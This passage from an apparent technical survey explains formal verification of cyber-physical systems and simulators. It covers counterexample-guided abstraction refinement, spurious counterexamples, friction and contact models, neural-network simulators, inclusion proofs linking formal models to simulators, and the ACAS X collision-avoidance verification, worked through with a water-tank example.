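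Abstract rendering keeps all of the simulator's behaviours if the simulator uses the splat renderer, because the theorem then covers every image from the permitted positions and scenes. But the airport scene came from Gazebo, a conventional robot simulator, and the team trained the splats on images of that scene. The bounds apply to the splat copy, and Gazebo's own images may fall outside them.

### Contact and friction

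A simulator's physics engine poses a different problem, because forces change abruptly when objects touch, slide or separate. One approach gives each situation its own mode, as in a hybrid automaton. For example, a wheel can be off the ground, gripping or sliding, so four wheels have 3⁴ = 81 combinations of modes. A robot hand with ten contact points has 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Impacts can also make the number of switches infinite. Suppose a ball falls from one metre and keeps half its speed at each bounce. Each flight between bounces lasts half as long as the one before, so in the equations the ball bounces infinitely often in about 1.35 seconds. A tool that follows one bounce at a time never gets past that moment. Its users can replace all bounces below some small height with a single mode, which is sound if that mode allows every position and speed the ball could have while bouncing.

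The other treatment uses set-valued forces. In the usual law of dry friction, a force of fixed size opposes the motion of a sliding object, while an object at rest can experience any force up to that size in either direction. A formal model can include this whole set instead of separate modes for gripping and sliding, and a reachability tool can treat the force like the tank's pump error. The friction coefficient can be uncertain too. For example, a car that starts sliding with locked wheels at 20 metres per second stops within 41 metres if the coefficient is at least 0.5.

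Allowing any force up to the limit at every speed would be simpler and still an over-approximation. But it would let friction push the car forwards, so the prover could not prove any stopping distance.

Neither treatment automatically covers the simulator, because physics engines often smooth out the abrupt change in friction at zero speed. Suppose an engine makes friction proportional to speed below 1 centimetre per second. A car parked on a slope of 1 in 10, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, then creeps downhill at 2 millimetres per second, or about 7 metres per hour. Under the ideal law the car never moves, but a proof of this in the formal model would not hold for the simulator. To include the simulator's behaviour, the formal model could allow any friction force up to the limit at speeds below 1 centimetre per second. A prover could then show only that the car never moves faster than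 that.

### Combining proved and tested parts

When some components are too hard to verify by proof, engineers can test those and prove claims about the others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. Its users write the environment as a program in Scenic, a language for describing random driving or flying scenes. For each component, they write a contract that specifies what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a proof in the theorem prover Lean, simulated tests or an explicit assumption.

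One of their examples is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind another. It estimates the distance by taking the middle of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The team assumed that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough and that the laser is accurate in clear weather. They proved in Lean that if two of the three readings are accurate, so is the middle one. The proof covered 35 per cent of scenes, and the tool used its eight hours of simulation on the others. Counting the covered scenes as successes, it found that the distance estimate stays within 10 centimetres of the truth in at least 95.59 per cent of runs, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

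The team also assumed that the brakes work as specified in at least 99 per cent of runs, again with 99.9 per cent confidence. At worst, perception and brakes never fail in the same run, so the failure rates add up:

4.41% + 1% = 5.41%.

A Lean proof shows that the car keeps its distance if both contracts hold and the braking logic, which was also proved correct, works as specified. Overall, the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of runs. The confidence in this bound is 0.999², or 99.8 per cent, provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Testing the perception system without the sensor assumptions gave 91.55 per cent for the same computing time.

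This guarantee is narrower than a proof about all runs. It concerns scenes drawn at random from the Scenic program, so changing how often it snows could change the figure. The failures might all occur in one kind of weather. The confidence level means that if someone repeated the testing procedure many times, at least 99.8 per cent of the resulting bounds would be correct. All of this depends on the assumptions about sensors and brakes, and Vin and colleagues note that the testing results apply only to the simulated system.

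In the second example, a drone flying along a wall had no failures in 1,738 simulated runs, and proofs and assumptions covered a further 1,980 scenes. With no failures in *n* scenes, the upper limit on the failure rate at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 6.9/*n*. For all 3,718 scenes, this gives a success rate of at least 99.81 per cent. Reducing the limit to one failure in a million would take 6.9 million scenes. Even if proofs and assumptions covered the same share of them, the simulations would take about 1.7 years at the speed of this experiment.

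### When the whole simulator is a network

In all these camera studies, equations still describe how the vehicle moves. Other simulators are neural networks throughout and predict the next state or image from data. Unlike an undocumented physics engine, such a network has an exact mathematical definition, built from weighted sums and simple functions such as the common rule that replaces negative values with zero. The main obstacle for a prover is then the network's size.

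A solver can represent this rule exactly with one yes-or-no variable for each neuron whose sign is not fixed. 1,000 such neurons give up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, although good tools rule out most of them in groups. Other tools calculate bounds layer by layer, which is faster but looser. A Lipschitz constant is also easy to calculate by multiplying together the largest possible magnifications of all the layers. If ten layers can each double a difference, the constant is 1,024, which is valid but usually far too high to be useful.

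A network's architecture affects how tight the bounds are. Akinwande and colleagues avoid layer normalization, a common component that divides by a quantity calculated from the input, because tools bound that division poorly. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies reachability analysis to networks used both as the controller and as the model of the motion.

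A learned simulator can also make it hard to state what to prove. It may store its state as hundreds of numbers without individual meanings, so no single number gives the distance to the car ahead. Defining the bad states then requires another network that estimates the distance from those numbers, and the proof also depends on that network's accuracy.

A smaller network that imitates the simulator is easier to analyse, but like the simplified generator in the taxiing study, it may omit some of the original's behaviours. Both networks are defined exactly, so a prover can in principle bound how far their predictions can differ in a single step. This calculation includes the large network once, whereas analysing a whole run of that network would include it at every step.

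## Counterexamples that the simulator cannot produce, and how refinement removes them

A prover that works on an over-approximation can report a spurious counterexample, which is a failure that the concrete model cannot produce. In the three-cell model of the tank, the run from the low cell through the middle cell to the high cell is spurious. Whoever receives the report has to work out whether the tank is unsafe or the three-cell model is too coarse.

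Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this work in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), using each spurious counterexample to decide which detail to put back into the abstraction. Robert Kurshan had published a similar idea in 1994, but his method could only leave a variable out or restore it completely. The newer method can also group a variable's values and split the groups step by step.

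### The refinement loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. Build an abstraction of the concrete model.
2. Check it. If the safety property holds, it also holds for the concrete model, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, trace the counterexample through the concrete model. If some concrete run follows it, report that run and stop.
4. If no concrete run follows it, find the group of states where the trace breaks, split that group and return to step 2.

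Clarke and colleagues take the groups for the first abstraction from the program's text. Two states share a group if every condition in the program and in the requirement has the same truth value in both. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values then form five groups. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the same group, but (2, 2) is in a group by itself because it also satisfies y = 2.

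Step 3 traces the path one set of states at a time. The first set contains the concrete starting states in the path's first group. Each later set contains the states in the next group that the concrete model can reach in one step from the previous set. If any set is empty, no concrete run follows the path and the counterexample is spurious. Otherwise, the tool picks a state from the last set and works backwards to assemble a real run. The concrete model was too large to check directly, but Grumberg points out that this calculation involves only the part of it along the path.

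A small example from both papers shows how a trace breaks. The concrete states are the numbers 1 to 12, in four groups of three, and the reported path visits the groups in order. The sets along it are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {9} and then the empty set, so the trace breaks in the third group, {7, 8, 9}. Its members play different parts:

- State 9 is a dead-end state. A run along the path reaches it but cannot continue to the fourth group.
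- State 7 is a bad state. It has a transition to the fourth group, but no run along the path reaches it.
- State 8 is irrelevant, since it is neither reachable along the path nor able to continue.

("Bad" here refers to a state's role in a false alarm, not to whether the state is unsafe.) The abstraction treats the whole group as one state, so it combines the way into 9 with the way out of 7. Putting 7 and 9 in different groups removes this path.

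A counterexample to a claim that something eventually happens can end in a loop that repeats forever, so checking it takes an extra step. Clarke and colleagues prove that the tool needs to follow the loop only once more than the number of states in the loop's smallest group. A concrete run that gets that far must have visited some state twice, and it can repeat the stretch between those visits forever. In the traffic light with green and yellow merged into "go", the counterexample's loop stays at "go", a group of two states. The tool therefore needs to follow it only three times, and the real light has turned red by the third, which rules out the counterexample.

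### The tank with one split

We can apply the same procedure to the tank without pump error. We add a final step to an alarm, which the model can take from any level of 2.5 metres or more, so that the path includes the overflow. The table shows the path that the prover reports.

| Group on the path | Levels that a real run can have there | Levels one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Low, [0, 1) | [0, 1) | [1.2, 1.7) |
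| Middle, [1, 2) | [1.2, 1.7) | [1.8, 2.05) |
| High, [2, 3) | [2, 2.05) | No alarm, since all levels are below 2.5 |

The trace breaks in the high cell, where levels from 2 to 2.05 are dead-end states, levels from 2.5 to 3 are bad states, and the levels in between are irrelevant states.

Suppose the tool splits the cell at 2.5 metres. Levels in the new cell [2, 2.5) lead to [2.2, 2.45), so the water stays in that cell. Levels in the middle cell lead no higher than 2.2. No transition from a reachable cell enters [2.5, 3), so the prover can now show that the tank never overflows.

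The rule that Clarke and colleagues use for the first abstraction would have avoided the false alarm. The requirement contains the condition "at least 2.5 metres", so the rule puts a boundary there from the start. Two groups are then enough, because every level from 0 to just below 2.5 leads to a level below 2.45. The three equal cells caused the false alarm because their boundaries were chosen without regard to the rim.

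### Where to split

Any cut from 2.05 to 2.5 metres would have separated the tank's dead-end and bad states. Ideally, a tool would choose the coarsest refinement, the one with the fewest new groups, to keep the abstraction small. With a single variable, one cut gives two groups, which is the fewest possible.

Separating the dead-end states from the bad states becomes harder with several variables, because the method splits the range of each variable (or cluster of related variables) separately, and each cut runs through the whole group. In an example from the 2003 paper, a group contains the nine combinations of two variables with three values each. One way of separating the dead-end and bad states produces six groups and another produces four.

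Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They show that a fast algorithm would also quickly solve the known hard problem of dividing a network into the fewest clusters whose members are all directly connected to one another. They also argue that even approximating the smallest size well is probably infeasible. The irrelevant states cause the difficulty, since each can go on either side. Without them, there is a single coarsest refinement, and a simple algorithm finds it quickly. The team's tool therefore counts all irrelevant states as bad ones and runs that algorithm. The result makes every required separation but sometimes has more groups than necessary.

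### Whether the loop ends

The loop always ends if the concrete model is finite. Every split increases the number of groups, which can't exceed the number of states. In the worst case, each group has one member, and the abstraction is as detailed as the concrete model. So the method always gives a correct answer in principle, although with 2⁵⁰⁰ states, any computer could run out of time or memory first.

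The tank shows what can go wrong with infinitely many states. If the tool counts irrelevant levels as bad, it cuts the high cell at 2.05 metres instead of 2.5. The levels from 2.05 to 3 then form one group, which still contains the overflow levels. The water does rise above 2.05 metres, so the abstraction has a path into this group and the prover reports another counterexample. The tool traces it, finds that it is spurious and cuts again.

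The splitting continues forever. The tool makes each cut at the edge of a range of levels that real runs reach after some number of steps. All those levels are below 2.4 metres, so the highest cut is always below 2.4 as well. Everything above that cut, including the overflow levels, belongs to one group, and the real water level eventually enters that group. The tank is safe, and a proof with two groups exists, but this way of splitting never finds it.

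Many newer tools choose their cuts by Craig interpolation, which extracts a condition from a proof that no concrete run follows the path. The condition must follow from the first part of the path, contradict the rest and mention only quantities that both parts share. For the tank, "the level is below 2.05" and "the level is below 2.5" both qualify when the water reaches the high cell. Only the second ends the loop, but the definition gives no basis for choosing it. The survey *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that refinement removes the spurious path but error paths of other lengths may remain.

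No rule for choosing cuts can make the loop end for every hybrid automaton, because an algorithm that always ended with the right answer would solve an undecidable problem. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) gives a partial guarantee for systems whose states are graphs and whose steps rewrite parts of those graphs. If the tool always examines the shortest counterexample first, it eventually finds a real one whenever the system is incorrect, but it may run forever if the system is correct.

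Such tools can therefore produce three results. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) lists them for C programs: a proof, a real counterexample, or a timeout, which leaves open whether the program is correct. A hundred spurious counterexamples before a timeout are no evidence that the next one would be spurious too.

### Results on chip designs

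Clarke and colleagues compared their tool with a model checker that only removes variables that cannot affect the requirement. Their tool cut the time from 2,343 to 546 seconds on a design for a PCI bus, and from 617 to 15 seconds on the largest of three industrial designs. On a smaller design called "guidance", it cut the time only from 35 to 30 seconds.

Their main test was the Fujitsu design that two other model checkers could not handle, a multimedia processor whose full description had about 61,500 lines. The team wanted to verify the transfers between the chip's buses, so they left out three operational units, which reduced the design to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path by hand. The tools received the remaining 500 or so latches, described in 9,500 lines of the model checker's input language. The rest of the process was automatic. The tool needed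 three refinement steps and found an error that an earlier team had missed when checking the design with a model checker restricted to states chosen by its users.

The "concrete model" in this experiment was itself a simplification made by people. The tool classified counterexamples as spurious by comparing them with the 500-latch description, not with the full chip.

Glusman, Kamhi and colleagues at Intel tested refinement on ten designs that the company's model checker could not finish in 48 hours (*Multiple-Counterexample Guided Iterative Abstraction Refinement*, 2003). Their tool cuts the circuit at chosen points and lets the signals there take any value. It refines the abstraction by moving the cut outwards to include more of the circuit. The table shows five of the ten designs.

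| Design | Rounds | Variables in the concrete model | Variables in the last abstraction | Total model-checking time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real1 | 1 | 627 | 132 | 4 minutes | Proved |
| Real2 | 10 | 627 | 167 | 2.2 hours | Proved |
| Real8 | 18 | 627 | 244 | 2.7 hours | Proved |
| Real9 | 77 | 903 | 192 | 5.5 hours | Proved |
| Real10 | 8 | 669 | 218 | 4 minutes | Error found |

In these cases the requirement depended on a fairly small part of the circuit, and the loop found that part. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the article reports no designs where the tool failed to reach an answer.

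The Intel tool traces a counterexample with a constraint solver instead of calculating sets of states. The solver searches for values of all the concrete variables at every step that obey the circuit's rules and agree with the reported path. The formula it solves can have hundreds of thousands of variables, but the length of the path determines the formula's length. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the counterexample is spurious.

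Glusman and colleagues also found that a tool need not eliminate the current counterexample in every round. Requiring it to do so can add a lot of irrelevant circuitry, so their tool looks for signals that matter to all counterexamples of the same length. For one design, restoring 4 signals per round took 26 rounds, only 8 of which removed the current counterexample. Restoring 16 per round took 7 rounds and gave a smaller final model. Restoring 24 took 6 rounds, but the final model had one and a half times as many variables as with 16.

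The number of refinement rounds is still a concern. *NeuroAbs* (2026) combines neural and symbolic methods to simplify hardware designs. It replaces parts of a design with unknown values. When a counterexample appears, it reduces the path to the inputs the violation depends on. If these include one of the unknown values, it restores the original statement that the value replaced.

### Hybrid systems

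In the three-cell tank, each transition matches a real step from some level, and a false alarm arises only when the abstraction combines these transitions into a run the tank can't make. Tools for hybrid systems have a second source of false alarms. They usually can't calculate exact successors, and if they overestimate where a cell leads, single transitions can be spurious too. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how refinement removes these transitions. The tool follows the reachable set along the counterexample, and if the set becomes empty, the counterexample is spurious. In the guide's example, the set is empty by the sixth step. The tool then deletes a transition only after proving that the real system can't make it.

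Transitions from a cell to itself cause a separate problem for claims about what eventually happens. The tank's middle cell has a genuine self-transition, but no run can repeat it forever. According to the guide, refinement can remove spurious self-transitions, while a method it calls direct certification can also remove genuine ones. A proof that the water always leaves the middle cell within two steps would justify deleting the self-transition, and the prover could then show that the level eventually reaches 2 metres.

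### Random systems and neural networks

If a requirement limits a probability, a counterexample often needs several paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Suppose the tank with surges, which has its rim at 3 metres, must have an overflow risk of at most 0.5 per cent within three steps. The three-cell model gave a bound of 10.9 per cent. One path, from low to middle to high to overflow, contributes 9 percentage points, because the model allows its three steps to have probabilities of 90, 100 and 10 per cent.

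Tracing the equations shows why this is too pessimistic. Without a surge in the first two steps, the water is below 2.05 metres, and a surge then raises it only to about 2.7 metres. A surge causes an overflow only if the water is already at 2.6 metres or higher, so the high cell should be split at 2.6. This single split lowers the bound to 1 per cent.

That is still above the limit. The largest remaining contribution comes from a normal step followed by two surges. The first surge would have to lift the water from the middle cell to at least 2.6 metres. This is possible only if the water is already at 1.8 metres or higher, but a normal first step never takes it above 1.7 metres. Splitting the middle cell at 1.8 metres lowers the bound to 0.1 per cent, which is the true maximum risk. Five well-placed cells therefore give a tighter bound than the equal grid, which gave 0.3 per cent with 96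 cells and a probability range for each.

A tool can raise false alarms about a neural network when it bounds each neuron separately. Suppose the input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs −*x* when *x* is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the results. The sum is the distance of *x* from zero, so it is at most 1. Separate bounds allow each neuron to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the sum to be as high as 2, so the tool cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5. The apparent violation requires both neurons to have large outputs at once, which no input causes. If the tool splits the input range at zero, one neuron always outputs 0 in each half, and the bound falls to 1.

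The tool can always make such splitting end for a single pass through a network of this type, because the network is linear once the tool has fixed which neurons are on. But each neuron can double the number of cases, and in a closed loop every control step adds another copy of every neuron.

### Abstractions that can give the answer "unknown"

A three-valued abstraction distinguishes transitions that definitely exist in the concrete model from those that only might, so a check can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false". This helps refinement because "false" always means a real failure. The tool doesn't have to trace the counterexample through the concrete model to find out whether it is spurious.

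Grumberg explains that when the answer is "unknown", the model checker also returns a cause. This is either a basic fact that holds for only some members of a group, or a transition that only some members can make. The tool then separates those members from the rest. In the tank with its rim at 2.5 metres, the cause is that only some levels in the high cell are overflows. The tool therefore splits the cell at 2.5 metres, and the next answer is "true". It never tries the cut at 2.05 metres that led to an endless loop.

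With the rim at 2 metres, the tank really does overflow, but the three-cell model again gives "unknown", because only some levels in the middle cell lead to the high cell in one step. The boundary between them is at 1.6 metres. After a split there and another at 0.8 metres in the low cell, every transition on the way to the overflow is certain:

- [0, 0.8) leads to [1, 1.6), which leads to [1.6, 2) and then to the high cell.
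- [0.8, 1) leads directly to [1.6, 2) and then to the high cell.

The answer is now "false", and it applies to every starting level.

Grumberg also uses the method for systems built from several components. She treats each component as an abstraction of the whole system in which everything that depends on the other components is unknown. Sometimes one component is enough for a definite answer. If not, the tool combines only the parts responsible for the "unknown" and never has to build the whole system.

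Besides special model checkers, this approach requires someone to establish which transitions are certain. That depends on a fact about every state in a group, which is easy to calculate from the tank's formula but cannot be observed in a few runs of a simulator.

### Replaying a counterexample in a simulator

All these methods trace paths through equations or code that a tool can analyse, but many simulators can only be run. A tester can still take the prover's counterexample, choose a starting state and disturbances that fit it, and run the simulator. If the run follows the path to a failure, the counterexample is real.

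If the simulator does not reproduce a counterexample, the conclusion depends on what the counterexample specifies. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a neural network to propose candidates, each with a particular starting state, input and time. The method simulates each candidate and marks it as spurious if the run does not reach an unsafe state. If the simulator has no randomness, this correctly rules out that one candidate. The method then excludes it and looks for another. This is reasonable for finding failures, but it would not prove safety, because removing single points from a continuous range never exhausts it.

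An abstract path represents a range of starting states and disturbances. In the tank with surges and its rim at 3 metres, the path from low to middle to high to overflow is real, but it requires a starting level between 0.2 and 0.6 metres and a surge at all three steps. If the tester picks starting levels at random and the simulator generates the surges, a run has a 0.04 per cent chance of following the path. After 1,000 runs, there is still a 67 per cent chance that none has followed it, and the tester might then wrongly conclude that the counterexample is spurious.

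The failure is easier to reproduce if the tester can trigger the surges. Then 40 per cent of starting levels reproduce it, and the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about 0.6 per cent. But the tester has to know which disturbances to trigger, and the abstract path may not specify them.

Testing each step of the path separately would also help, but *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) points out that a black-box model generally cannot be started from an arbitrary state. Even where it can, confirming each step does not confirm the whole path. In the original tank, a run from 0.5 to 1.45 metres confirms the transition from low to middle, and a run from 1.9 to 2.15 metres confirms the one from middle to high. The two runs do not form a single trajectory, because the first ends at 1.45 metres and the second starts at 1.9. Corso and colleagues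 describe search methods that connect such segments and then try to close the gaps, in one case by refining the cells until an actual counterexample appears. If no counterexample exists, the search has no natural stopping point.

If simulation wrongly rejects a counterexample, the consequences depend on what the tool does next. *Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata* uses numerical simulation to validate counterexamples. If validation fails, the method splits part of the automaton and builds a more precise over-approximation. As long as each new model is a true over-approximation, a real failure that the simulation missed remains in it and can turn up again, so the mistake only makes the analysis take longer. If a tool instead deletes a path or transition because several replays have failed, the real failure may disappear from the model, and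 a later proof may be false.

To show that a path is spurious, the tester needs information that covers the runs nobody has tried, such as a limit on how strongly the outcome depends on the start. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) notes that, with sound estimates of this kind, finitely many simulations can cover an infinite range of parameters. The original tank needs only one simulation. A run that starts at 0.5 metres reaches 1.45 metres after one step and 1.925 metres after two. Every permitted start is within 0.5 metres of this one, and each step halves the difference, so after two steps all runs are within 0.125 metres of 1.925. None is above 2.05 metres, so the path to an overflow at that step is spurious. If the pump can be off by up to *d* metres at each step, the range widens by 1.5*d* on either side.

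The runs cannot supply this limit, since the simulator could behave quite differently between the starting levels that a tester has tried. Someone has to derive the limit from the code, or prove that a formal model covers the simulator along the path and then trace the path through that model. Trying every possible input would also work, since a computer stores only finitely many numbers, but the tank's starting level alone can take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values from 0 to 1 in the standard 64-bit format.

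### Behaviour missing from the concrete model

A counterexample is spurious only relative to a particular concrete model. Refinement brings the abstraction closer to that model, including its errors. If the concrete model lacks a behaviour that the real system has, refinement can't add it, and may remove it if the coarse abstraction allowed it.

This happens to the tank if the simulator's pump can deliver up to 20 centimetres too much. A simulated run can then start at 0.8 metres and rise to 1.8, 2.3 and finally 2.55 metres, where the tank overflows. The original three-cell abstraction includes this run as a path that goes from low to middle to high and stays there. The formula without pump error has no such run, so a tool that uses the formula as its concrete model correctly treats the alarm as spurious. After the split at 2.5 metres, the abstraction no longer allows the step from 2.3 to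 2.55, and the prover reports that the tank is safe.

Every step of the refinement was correct, and the result is true of the formula. Before the split, the prover reported an overflow that the simulator can produce, although for a reason unrelated to the pump. A tester would have seen the tank overflow by replaying the alarm with the pump at its highest setting and continuing one step past the reported path.

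## Does the proof cover the simulator that testing used?

The prover's verdict on the refined tank model was correct, yet the simulator could still overflow, because its pump had an error that the formula lacked. Anyone who wants to apply a proof about a formal model to a simulator needs an argument that connects the two. It has four premises:

1. No run of the formal model reaches a bad state.
2. Every run of the simulator is also a run of the formal model. This condition is inclusion.
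3. Every state that is bad in the simulator is also bad in the formal model.
4. Both models use the same controller and record states at the same moments, and the proof covers runs at least as long as the simulator's.

Therefore, no run of the simulator reaches a bad state, by the same reasoning that carries a safety proof from an abstraction to its concrete model. Strictly speaking, premise 4 is part of premise 2, since a different controller produces different runs, but it is listed separately because people can carefully compare two sets of equations and still overlook the controller. If the two models describe their states differently, a simulation relation has to match those states.

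### How the premises fail

Premise 1 fails if the prover has a bug or doesn't control its own numerical errors. A correct result can also be empty. If a typo requires the tank's starting level to be above 1 metre and below 0, the formal model has no runs, and a prover will correctly report that none overflows. Premise 1 is then true and premise 2 is false for every run of the simulator, but the output looks like that of a useful proof.

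Premise 3 depends on how the simulator and the formal model each define an overflow. Suppose the simulated tank has an outlet pipe at 2.3 metres, and the simulator reports an overflow as soon as water enters it. In a run that starts at 0.9 metres, the water passes that height at the fourth step, so the simulator reports an overflow even though the formal model, whose rim is at 2.5 metres, is provably safe. A higher threshold in the simulator, such as 2.7 metres, would do no harm, because a proof that the water stays below 2.5 metres also covers it.

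Differences in timing are harder to notice. The tank's formula gives the water level only at the end of each step. Suppose the simulator uses shorter steps, and its pump delivers the whole 1.2 metres before the drain opens. Water at 2 metres then rises to 3.2 before falling to 2.2. The simulator matches the formula exactly at the end of each of the formula's steps, but every run overflows by the third.

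A proof may also cover a shorter run than the tests do. The quadrotor proof in the competition for neural controllers covers five seconds, so it implies nothing about the rest of a one-minute test flight. If engineers retrain a controller after the proof, they test a different network from the one the prover analysed.

Rounding can break inclusion even when the code copies the formula exactly. In exact arithmetic, the tank's level never reaches 2.4 metres, and in the 64-bit format it also stops just short. But graphics hardware and many fast simulators use a 32-bit format, in which the nearest number to 1.2 is about 1.20000005. A 32-bit program for the tank reaches about 2.4000001 metres after about two dozen steps and stays there, so the claim that the water never reaches 2.4 metres is false for that program. The claim about the rim is still true of both the formula and the program.

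### How much pump error the proof tolerates

The original formula doesn't include the runs that the pump error causes, however small the error is. The remedy is to add the error to the formal model, where it may take any value from −*d* to *d* metres at every step, and prove safety again.

The new proof follows the old one. If the level is below 2.4 + 2d, the next level is below

0.5(2.4 + 2d) + 1.2 + d = 2.4 + 2d.

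Every run starts below 1 metre, so no run reaches 2.4 + 2*d* metres, which is exactly the height of the rim when *d* = 0.05. This confirms the 5-centimetre limit found earlier by adding up the errors. The limit holds whether the error is constant, random or as unfavourable as possible at every step.

The proof correctly fails for pump errors above 5 centimetres. If the pump delivers 6 centimetres too much every time, the level approaches 2.52 metres, and every run overflows at the seventh step.

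Here *d* is a gap bound, an upper limit on how far the simulator's next state can be from the formal model's prediction. The calculation reduces a question about endless runs to one about single steps. The value of *d* has to come from knowledge of the simulator, not from the calculation.

### Three routes to inclusion

| Route | What people need | What inclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the formal model from the simulator's code | Code whose every operation has a known meaning | A translation that covers everything each operation can do |
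| Prove a relation between two separately written models | Both models in a formal language | A proof that one model can copy each step of the other |
| Measure a gap bound and add it as a disturbance | A simulator that can start from chosen states | Samples, and a limit on how much the gap varies between them |

In the 32-bit tank program, halving a number is exact, apart from negligible effects near zero. The stored value of 1.2 is off by less than 0.00000005, and rounding the sum adds an error of at most 0.00000012 as long as the level stays below 4 metres. So the program satisfies x′ = 0.5x + 1.2 + e, with the error e below 0.0000002 metres. By the calculation above, its level stays below 2.4000004 metres, which is consistent with the 2.4000001 metres it actually reaches.

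Abstract rendering applies the same idea to a whole renderer, operation by operation, but its proof leaves out rounding. With this approach, a tool can repeat the derivation whenever the developers change the code. If the code calls a library that nobody can inspect, the tool can allow any output from it, which keeps every behaviour but may make the model useless. The derivation also has to match the compiled program, since a compiler may change the rounding by combining or reordering arithmetic operations.

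### A proof that relates two models

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use a logic in which the relation between two models is itself a formula. The models are hybrid programs, which combine assignments, tests, choices, loops and differential equations. The formula α ≤ β, read as "α refines β", is true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. One axiom transfers safety:

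α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ),

where [β]φ means that φ holds after every run of β. If β is the formal model and α the simulator, this axiom turns inclusion and a proof about the formal model into a proof about the simulator.

One step of the tank with an imperfect pump looks like this:

e := ∗; ?(−0.05 ≤ e ≤ 0.05); x := 0.5x + 1.2 + e.

The asterisk gives *e* an arbitrary value, and the question mark ends any run that fails the test. A more detailed model might replace the first two instructions with e := 0.01x, which describes a pump that delivers slightly more when the tank is fuller. This program refines the original only while the level is between −5 and 5 metres, because outside that range the error is too large. Prebet and Platzer call a refinement that depends on its surroundings "local". Anyone who uses one must prove that its condition holds wherever they apply it. That is easy here because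 a level below 2.5 metres leads to another level below 2.5 metres.

The two researchers also give rules for carrying a refinement of one part over to the whole program, so engineers who change a component don't have to prove everything again. Such rules need care, because a change that is harmless in a single pass can stop a loop. Suppose someone adds to a program a test that a new variable equals 0, followed by an assignment that sets it to 1. Nothing else uses the variable, and if it starts at 0, a single pass runs as before. But in a loop, the second pass fails the test and the run ends. If this happened in a formal model, a safety proof would cover only one pass, while the simulator kept going.

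A physics engine is not a hybrid program, so to use this route, somebody would have to write a hybrid program that describes the engine and then show that the program's runs include the engine's runs.

### ACAS X

When one of the two descriptions is too large for a prover, people can still compare them point by point. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) did this in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, for a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for airliners. ACAS X advises pilots to change or keep their vertical speed so that no other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its designers used a probabilistic model to compute a table of scores for each possible advisory. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest entries and chooses the advisory with the highest score.

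*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that the core table has 29,212,664 interpolation regions, which produce at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin and colleagues therefore left the table out of their formal model. In the model, the system may give any advice as long as the aircraft are in a "safe region" for that advice, and the pilot may respond in any way that complies. They proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that the aircraft never come too close in this model. They then had to check whether the real table gives only advice that the model allows, which is inclusion for the controller.

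The safe regions are based on the weakest response that still complies with the advice. Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the pilot reacts at once with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. After ten seconds the aircraft has climbed at least 211 feet. If a second aircraft in level flight first comes within 500 feet horizontally at that moment, the two are safe if the second is less than 111 feet above the first one's starting height, because the first then passes more than 100 feet above it.

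The team wrote these regions in two forms and proved them equivalent. The first refers to all future moments, which suits the proof. The second consists of inequalities about present positions and speeds, so a computer can check a table entry without following trajectories. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that generates the second form automatically.

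*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the analysis to advice that the system can still correct later. The table below combines results from both articles. A counterexample here is a grid point where the system's advice lies outside its safe region although other advice would lie inside.

| Check | Points examined | Counterexamples |
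|---|---|---|
| 2015, pilot reacts at once | 649 billion | 15.6 billion |
| 2015, pilot reacts after 3 seconds | 649 billion | 15.2 billion |
| 2016, pilot follows one piece of advice forever | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| 2016, system may correct its advice once | 649 billion | 32 to 899 million |

The ranges cover 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. In the 2015 check with a 3-second delay, 97.7 per cent of the points were not counterexamples. That figure includes points at which no available advice is provably safe, for example because the aircraft are already too close, so it is not the share that the team proved safe.

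Many counterexamples are false alarms, because the safe regions are cautious and the real system often corrects itself in time. Others revealed faults. In one, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. One is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table tells the lower pilot not to climb, and the aircraft then pass within 67 feet. The development team traced the fault mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began to improve them.

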